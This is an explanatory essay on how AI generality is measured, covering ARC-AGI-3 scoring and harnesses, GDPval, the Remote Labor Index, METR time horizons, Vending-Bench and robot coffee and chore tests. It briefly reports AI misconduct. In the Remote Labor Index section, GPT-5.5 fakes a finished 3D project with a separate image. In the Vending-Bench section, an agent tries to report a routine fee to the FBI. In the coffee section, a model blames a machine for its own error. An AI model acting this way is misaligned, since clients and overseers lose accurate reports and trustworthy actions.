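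Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes stand for or how to win. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise only explains how to submit a move. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of language and culture would not help. Players need only very basic ideas to start with, such as that objects persist and collide and that some objects pursue goals. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine things the player has learned.

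ARC Prize has published 25 of the games as a demonstration and keeps 110 private. It uses 55 of those to test companies' models and reserves the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones.

### How ARC Prize scores a game

The score depends on how many actions a player needs when playing a game for the first time. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play without instructions at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level, *h*, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts.

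A model that completes the level in *a* actions scores

(*h* / *a*)²

The ratio *h* / *a* is capped at 1.15, so a model gains little by finding a trick to skip most of a level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, where completing the level would earn 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose the baselines for the first three levels are 10, 20 and 30 actions, and a model completes them in 10, 40 and 30 but fails the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 1, and its score for the game is

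(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 30%

The overall score is the average across games, so it is not the percentage of games solved. A model that finished every level but always took 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%.

When ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people out of ten finished each game. A typical person would not finish them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The baseline is more demanding than that average because it excludes everyone who failed to complete the level.

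### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The later models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better, and ARC Prize studied 160 of their runs to find out why. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the findings. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never determined that it had to line up the container to copy a picture. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game Breakout and planned accordingly, so its knowledge of existing games hindered it in learning a new one.

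Scores then rose quickly. In July, Claude Opus 5 took a wide lead with 30.16%, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, The Decoder reported. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model ran in a different harness each time. A *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and prompts during a test.

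ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

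| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact and at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally needed about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they won. However, the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

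### What the gap between the harnesses shows

Astra evidently depends heavily on remembering its earlier reasoning. When it can't remember that reasoning, thinking more on each move makes up for only part of the loss. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with reasoning turned off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

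That headline goes too far, though. In July, OpenAI had tried the same two memory features on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private games, so the memory features can't explain its result by themselves. Astra also scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%. TNW is right that people should not compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because that gap reflects both a better model and a different harness.

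Some harnesses help in a different way, because they contain their builders' own understanding of the games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games and then tried them on the others. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, which develops harness software, reports that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with its product, a figure that would need independent confirmation on the private games.

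Astra's adapter does not appear to contain solutions of this sort. OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, for work unrelated to puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a warning from independent researchers that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation, but the adapter that ARC Prize describes only changes how the model's reasoning and history are stored, and adds no advice about the games.

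In one way, the adapter allows a fairer comparison with people. Human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, while the Standard harness erases everything the model did not write down. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and that a future AGI should be able to cope with them. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standardised approach as fair after OpenAI's July experiment. It now publishes both scores. The 99.9% score is the better guide to what Astra can do when used as OpenAI intends. The 62.7% score shows a weakness in deciding what to write down for later, which could matter in a project too long for any memory feature to preserve in full.

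### Is the score evidence of AGI?

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model". OpenAI also quoted a much narrower claim from Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalization but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It noted that it had said at the test's launch that a top score would not prove AGI.

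A company can prepare a model for a type of game without seeing the private test games, which is one reason for caution. It can generate huge numbers of similar tasks, have a model solve them, check the answers automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for example, correctly used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

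ARC Prize gave the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different mechanics to make such preparation less useful, and its report on Astra contains no evidence that OpenAI trained the model on imitations. But developers can still learn the format from the public games, and the best score rose from under 1% to almost 100% in less than six months. Outsiders can't tell how much of that rise came from a broad improvement in learning and how much from practice at this kind of game.

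Other companies have since caught up. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Whether those scores are more comparable to Astra's 62.7% or its 99.9% depends on the harness. The best models' scores are now too close to distinguish them, but the test still separates them from smaller models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at the older puzzles doesn't guarantee that a model can explore an unfamiliar game.

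### Finishing Pokémon

Finishing a long commercial game can be weaker evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar games than solving a few small puzzles. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, had finished Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game that takes most people tens of hours. FireRed came out in 2004, and the web has many guides to every stage of it. A model trained on that text may know where to go and what to do before it starts to play.

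The harness also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol used a "vision-only" harness, so it had to work out the situation from pictures of the screen. Another harness might read the character's position directly from the game's memory, list the nearby exits or calculate a route. Its builder would have solved the parts of the game that involve seeing and finding the way, and the model would get the credit. Two models that have both "beaten Pokémon" may therefore have done quite different things. A vision-only harness removes this help, but the model can still use what it learned about the game in training.

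OpenAI says the lost memory explains much of why Sol succeeded at commercial games but failed at ARC's puzzles. It does explain some of the difference, since restoring the memory almost tripled Sol's score on the public games. But the new score of 38.3% was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average tester. Sol's familiarity with Pokémon probably explains some of the remaining difference.

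A better commercial example is Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the period covered by Sol's training text. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, showed Sol winning one of the game's randomised daily challenges. Sol could not have read a guide to the game, although it may well have read about the first Slay the Spire, which is similar.

### An unfamiliar game is still a closed world

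The main objection to all these tests is that a new game is still a game. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The designers have made sure that a solution exists, and people who find it usually take less than ten minutes. Nothing changes while the player thinks, and a player who makes a mistake loses only a few moves. ARC Prize accepts the objection and writes that the test "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

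The objection is weaker against ARC-AGI-3 than against chess, because a chess program starts with all the rules and a definition of winning. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover both by trying things to see what they do, guessing at a goal and changing the plan when the guess is wrong. A person starting an unfamiliar job has to do much the same. The feedback is also limited, because the player sees the effect of every move immediately but finds out whether it was useful only on completing the level.

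Still, the test makes these demands in close to their easiest form. Someone new to managing a shop can't restart the week after ordering the wrong stock. Suppliers and customers act without waiting for a turn, and the manager may never find out why sales fell. A system could learn very well when experiments are easy to run and repeat but poorly otherwise, and ARC-AGI-3 would not reveal the difference. High scores on 55 hidden games are much stronger evidence of general learning than a win at chess, because a program built for a single game would fail nearly all of them. But the games are small, orderly worlds, and nobody has used them to test whether a system that learns them well could also learn to manage a shop.

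Ying and colleagues would answer that they want to add games with longer timescales, richer stories and more complicated dealings between players. Their definition even allows a game that simulates running a business for a year. But such a game would take a long time to play, and its designer would have to decide what counts as running the business well. The team avoided both problems in the first 100 games by choosing ones that were short and had a measurable score. As games become more like real work, they lose the speed and clear scoring that made them attractive as tests, and the case for testing the system on the work itself gets stronger.

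## Would doing paid work across many occupations be a sign?

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do. A list in Nilsson's lecture slides includes office jobs, such as receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, and manual jobs, such as housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the test as more demanding than having a robot attend university and earn a degree.

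OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This is close to Nilsson's test, but it counts economic value instead of jobs, so an hour of a surgeon's work weighs more than an hour of a cleaner's. It also requires machines to do the work better than people, not just acceptably. The value of work also changes, because once software can do a task for a few cents, the task is worth less and people move to work that the software can't do.

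Neither wording rules out thousands of narrow systems, one for each job. Nilsson wanted to avoid that, so he argued for a single system that people could teach to do any job. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain why this matters with the example of electronic calculators, which replaced the clerks who did arithmetic by hand but could not learn new jobs as the clerks could. A system that did all current remote work, without special preparation for the test, would probably be able to learn new jobs as they appeared. It would also come closer to Hanson's standard of breadth comparable to the whole economy.

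Nobody has run the full employment test. Researchers have instead sampled paid work, and their results depend heavily on which work they sample.

### GDPval: one task at a time

*GDPval*, an OpenAI paper by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. The researchers chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if a language model classed at least 60% of its tasks as digital, giving more weight to important and frequent tasks. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

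Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. The median task takes a professional five hours, and the longest takes 100.

To grade a task, another expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks the human's and the model's work without being told which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, where graders judged its work at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Graders could sometimes have identified a model's work, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so scores depend partly on who grades the work.

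Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts how serious GPT-5's failures were. The experts most often judged the work usable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for errors such as wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version.

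A score near 50% means experts have little preference between the two pieces of work. It does not mean the model could do half the job, because someone else has already decided what needs doing and collected the files. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The tasks also leave out conversations with colleagues, proprietary software and unwritten knowledge.

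The cost of checking the work reduces the benefit too. On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do one of the published tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the expert tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the human's time and *w* the model's win rate, the expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

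GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of comparisons. If the expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each output and 404 minutes doing the task themselves in the other 61% of cases, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model alone is 90 times as fast as the expert, but an expert who tries the model first is only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. With these review times, a model saves time only if it wins more than about 28% of comparisons. GPT-4o won 12.5%, so trying it first made the work slower.

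Those scores date from 2025, and newer models have replaced all the ones in the study. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests more recent models on 122 long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, drawn from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. Gemini's average score was higher, at 77.4%, which suggests that it often got most of a task right without finishing it.

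### The Remote Labor Index: whole projects

Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including architecture, animation, product design, audio editing and data analysis. They bought most of the projects from people who had done them for clients on Upwork, an online freelance market. A typical project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set cost about $144,000.

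Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects paid less than average, so it earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of the total. Many failures were basic. About 18% of submissions had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

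By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. With a sample this small, chance alone could move Fable 5's figure by four or five percentage points either way. The increase from 2.5% also can't all be due to better models, because the harness improved too. The original agents had a budget of $30 a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, whereas Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work before submission.

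The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It had matched the judge to human verdicts on older models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this could happen. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom with realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude model and produced the attractive picture separately with an image generator. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are poor at operating that kind of software.

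### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model usually fails it. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, so a model with a four-hour *time horizon* may finish a four-hour task in minutes. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a program can check most of the results.

METR has each model attempt many tasks and then fits a curve to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

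*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A computer finds the values of *h* and *k* that make the observed results most probable. With the invented results below, *h* would be about four hours and *k* about 1.

| Time a person needs | Successes in 20 attempts | Success rate on the curve |
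|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 19 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 16 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 20% |

This model's 50% horizon is four hours, but its 80% horizon is one hour, and its 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. Which horizon to use depends on how serious a failure would be. Someone who can check the result quickly and try again may be happy with 50%, but a hospital or a payroll office would need a higher success rate.

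METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

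This is because the suite has few tasks that long. If a model succeeds at most of them, its 50% point lies beyond the data and METR has to extrapolate. Suppose, with *k* still at 1, that a model completes eight of ten 16-hour tasks. Its estimated horizon would be 64 hours. With seven successes it would be 37 hours, and with nine it would be 144. One faulty task or one lucky attempt could change the estimate that much. METR would need more tasks that take days or weeks, and it would have to pay skilled people to spend that long on each.

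### Twenty steps at 95%

Long tasks are hard partly because small errors add up. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the worker gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the job. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Raising the success rate for each step to 98.9% would raise the chance of finishing the whole job to 80%. A small improvement on a test of single steps can therefore mean that a system can finish much longer jobs. For the same reason, a model that almost always answers a single question correctly may still be unsuitable for a week's work.

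In real work, the steps are rarely independent. A worker who checks the results can fix mistakes. Catching and fixing four out of five would reduce the error rate per step from 5% to 1% and raise the chance of success to 82%. The Remote Labor Index harness includes a critic for this purpose.

Errors may also cluster in certain jobs. A system might make no mistakes in 90% of jobs but get only half the steps right in the other 10%, perhaps because those jobs require software it can't operate. It would get 95% of all steps right on average but complete about 90% of the jobs. The employer's main problem would then be recognising the other 10% in advance.

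The success rate can also be lower than 36% if the system becomes less reliable as the job goes on. If it gets each of the first ten steps right 95% of the time but each of the last ten only 90% of the time, it finishes about 21% of jobs. A system that loses track of its earlier decisions might decline this way, and having it run a business for months is a good test for this.

### Putting an agent in charge of a business

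Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's cofounders, proposed such a test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). An AI system would start with $100,000 and try to turn it into $1 million by selling goods online. It would have to find a product, negotiate with a manufacturer, write advertisements and deal with customers, and profit is an unusually clear score for such varied work.

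Vending-Bench, a simulation that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, is a smaller test of paid work. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks up products, emails suppliers, sets prices and restocks the machine, while software simulates the suppliers and customers. The score is the agent's net worth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried it finished with $844.

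Its worst run, however, ended with less money than it started with. In bad runs, agents misread a delivery date or forgot an order, then strayed further and further from the task. One tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime. The average score doesn't show these bad runs, although the owner of a single shop would care about them most. The human baseline is also poor because it comes from a single attempt.

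Real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones. When Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office in 2025, staff talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. A second phase, with newer models and improved tools, went better. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra responded in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI. She gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of useful work the model still could not do. She blamed weaknesses in learning on the job and long-term memory, which matter little in tasks finished in one sitting.

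But one business is a small sample of the economy, and profit depends on competitors as well as skill. If every shop used the same agent, an opportunity one of them found would soon disappear, so a good agent could make less money than a worse one had made a year earlier.

### Why the results disagree

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval, an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index and a time horizon of 214 minutes. These measures conflict more sharply for Claude Opus 4.6. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, slightly longer than the median Remote Labor Index project. If that horizon carried over to the index, the model would complete about half the projects of that length, but it passed only 4.17% of all projects.

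The type of work explains much of this. METR's software tasks suit language models, and many GDPval tasks produce documents. The Remote Labor Index has far more 3D design, video and audio, where an agent must look at or listen to its output and notice what is wrong. The agents tested did well on the Index's projects that resembled the other tests, including report writing and interactive charts.

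Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty across such different work. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall as projects got longer. Current models fail to transcribe a short piece of music, but they can finish in minutes some illustrations that would take a person hours. On GDPval, win rates did fall as tasks got longer, as success rates do on METR's tasks. A time horizon therefore describes a model's ability at a certain kind of work, and the model may not be able to do other jobs of the same length.

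The standards of success also differ. A GDPval grader can prefer a model's report even if both reports need corrections, while a freelance client needs every file to open and no part to be missing. The way an agent uses a computer also affects its results, as GPT-5 passed 1.7% of the freelance projects using typed commands but 0.8% using a mouse and keyboard to operate the screen.

| Measure | Sample | Human comparison | Grading |
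|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, 44 occupations | A professional's finished work | Blind ranking by experts |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | The freelancer's finished work | Three evaluators judging as a client would |
| METR time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Time skilled people take | Mostly automatic |
| Vending-Bench | One simulated business | One person's attempt | Net worth |

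A high score on one of these tests is good evidence that a model can do work similar to the tasks sampled. A model's lowest scores are more informative about its generality, because they show the limits of its ability.

### What has happened in workplaces

AI systems may be able to do a lot of paid work without having a matching effect on the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages that people often confuse: what systems can do, how far organisations deploy them, and how society changes as a result. The evidence from 2026 shows large effects on some activities and much smaller effects on final results.

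Software is the clearest case. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). The gap between the first two figures could arise because writing code is only part of the work of a release. If it took 36% of the time and became 2.8 times as fast, while design, testing and approval took as long as before, the total time would fall to 77% of what it was, enough for 30% more releases. Downloads also depend on whether people want more software.

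Firms are adopting AI faster than they are profiting from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reported that among US firms of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

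Employment has changed mainly for the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found no widespread displacement, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Employers may be giving AI simple tasks that beginners used to do. The gap alone can't prove that, because hiring also responds to interest rates and to earlier overhiring in the technology industry.

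A study of freelance contracts on Upwork allows a more direct comparison with the Remote Labor Index, which also uses Upwork. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes the study, in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, examined 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while price became more useful.

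Demand began to fall at a time when no agent could complete more than a few percent of whole projects. Both findings can hold because a client can use ChatGPT to write a short text and never post the job, or can hire a cheaper freelancer who uses it. AI can thus reduce demand for a kind of work without being able to do all of it. It can also create demand. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, reports larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

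Adoption often lags behind capability. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because firms had to reorganise their work and governments had to change rules. A company may also be unable to let an agent see confidential records, or unwilling to accept liability for its mistakes. If checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it, even a capable system saves little time.

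Firms can also adopt AI faster than its capabilities justify. Executives may buy software because competitors have, or cut jobs in expectation of improvements that have not happened. Surveys usually count a firm as an adopter even if its staff only use a chatbot to draft emails. Adoption is better evidence of generality when firms keep using a system for a whole job after seeing its mistakes, and stop having people check everything it does.

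### Jobs away from the computer

All four measures cover only work on a computer, so they leave out jobs like Nilsson's cleaner and roofer's helper. An occupation needs to be only 60% digital to qualify for GDPval, so even a perfect score would leave out up to 40% of the tasks in some occupations. Anyone who claims from such scores that a system meets OpenAI's definition is assuming either that digital work makes up most of the value of all work or that AI would soon be able to do physical work too.

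One answer is to limit the claim to cognitive tasks, which is what many people, including Hassabis, mean by "AGI". A system that could do every remote job would be extremely general in that sense even without a body, and it could instruct people to do the physical part of other work. That answer is reasonable, but current tests don't cover all remote work either. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, because it requires talking with a client; project management, because it requires a team; and search engine optimisation, because the client has to wait to see whether the work succeeded. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system scoring 100% might still do worse than people at such jobs.

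Success at digital work also does not show that success at physical work would follow, because practice is much slower and more expensive away from a computer. A roofer's helper works on a different roof each week, in changing weather, with materials that break when dropped. Nilsson counted this as one job among many, but a machine would need abilities for it that tasks with spreadsheets or slide decks cannot test.

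## Would robots working in unfamiliar places be a sign?

Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak once said in an interview that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Some years later, researchers met at the University of Tennessee to plan a route to AGI. They wanted tasks that a general system could do but a hand-coded narrow one could not, and one researcher turned Wozniak's remark into a test. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* sets out the test's rules.

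The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home. The resident has agreed to take part but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robotics. The robot must knock or ring, explain itself, find the kitchen, find the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the resident's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

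Pouring accurately from a pot into a cup is a small part of the task. The robot also has to recognise a coffee machine it has never seen, understand someone who points at a cupboard, and put many small steps in a workable order. Engineers usually define a problem before giving it to a narrow system, but this robot, in Foresight Institute's words, "has to find the problems as well as to solve them".

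An engineer could store every coffee machine on the market in a database, but could not write out the movements for every combination of machine, container and worktop. Building a coffeemaker into the robot would be a *degenerate solution*, a way of meeting the wording of a threshold without the ability it is meant to test. The requirement to find the equipment in the house rules this out. Foresight Institute guesses that a 10-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of demonstrations and practice in a variety of them.

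In a harder test, the robot must do the laundry, clean up and cook a meal in several randomly chosen houses. It gets the same help as a house-sitter, such as a short talk with the owner about where things are and which appliances are unreliable. To do the laundry, it has to judge fabrics and return to the machine an hour later. To clean, it has to tell rubbish from belongings, and a mistake can be permanent. To cook, it also has to manage heat, timing and hygiene. A robot that can only make coffee would fail, and using several houses makes a lucky pass less likely.

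The test's designers would still have to decide how many failures to allow. If failures are independent, a robot that completes each chore 95% of the time has only a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of completing all three chores in each of five houses.

### The coffee test with human hands

A person can also take the robot's place in this test. In *can claude teach me to make coffee*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author walked around a London flat following written instructions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only photographs. Claude mistook a blue Thermos mug for a French press and cocoa powder for instant coffee, although a jar of instant coffee stood next to the cocoa. It never asked to see the rest of the kitchen, where there was a kettle, and settled for a saucepan. The author ended up with a drinkable cup after helping at most stages.

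One commenter turned the result into a rough time horizon. Claude made three mistakes that it could not have recovered from alone, in a job that would take an experienced person about seven minutes. That is one such mistake every 2.3 minutes. If mistakes occur at a constant rate, the chance of working for *t* minutes without one is *e*^(−*t*/2.3), which falls to 50% at

2.3 × ln 2 ≈ 1.6 minutes

With only three mistakes to go on, the commenter put the plausible range at 33 seconds to eight minutes.

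Other readers repeated the experiment at home. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made no real mistakes in a smaller, tidier flat, and GPT-5.5 took six minutes and made one slip. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both failed. One of them reported that an espresso machine was broken, when its instructions had repeatedly directed the reader to the wrong button. We can't rank the models from single attempts in different kitchens, and a person directing someone from photographs would also find the task hard. But motors and grippers didn't cause the failures, because a person carried out the instructions.

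### From a camera image to a moving arm

In its announcement *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence calls generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. The company builds *vision-language-action models* for many kinds of robot. Developers make these by taking a model trained on text and images and training it further to produce movements.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe how one works on a wheeled robot with two arms. Suppose someone gives it the instruction "put the dishes in the sink". The model receives images from four cameras, along with the current position of the robot's joints. It first writes a short text naming the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate". It then generates the next short stretch of movement. If *o* is what the cameras and sensors report, *ℓ* the instruction, *s* the subtask and *a* the movement, the model's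 probabilities factor as

*p*(*a*, *s* | *o*, *ℓ*) = *p*(*a* | *o*, *s*) × *p*(*s* | *o*, *ℓ*)

The first factor is the choice of a movement to carry out a subtask, and the second is the choice of the subtask itself. The original instruction doesn't appear in the first factor, so it affects the arms' movements only through the subtask. If the model picks the wrong subtask, the robot may carry it out accurately but fail to do what it was asked.

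A smaller part of the network, the action expert, produces the movement. During training, the developers mix a recorded movement with random noise, and the network learns to predict the difference between the two. In use, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in ten steps. This produces 50 targets for each second of movement, covering the arms, grippers, torso and wheels, and simple controllers drive the motors toward them. No separate program plans a path or checks for collisions.

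The model learns mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, including arms fixed to tables, and from labelled images and questions on the web.

A newer model from the same company also learns from failures. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) labelled recordings by speed, by quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and by whether the robot was making a mistake. When running the model, they set the labels to high speed, quality 5 and no mistakes. As they trained on larger but sloppier sets of laundry recordings, the version with labels kept improving, while versions without them could get worse. The model can also receive a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later,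 which helps when instructions are vague about, for instance, how to grip a fridge handle.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, with ten trials per task. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and each task took about two to five minutes. The team reports consistent success, but it gave partial credit, so a score of 50% could mean that a robot moved half the dishes in every trial or all of them in half the trials.

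Their experiment varying the number of training locations is more informative. They trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations and tested them in mock homes that none of them had seen. Performance generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves, so for these chores, a robot with enough varied experience gained little from having seen the home before.

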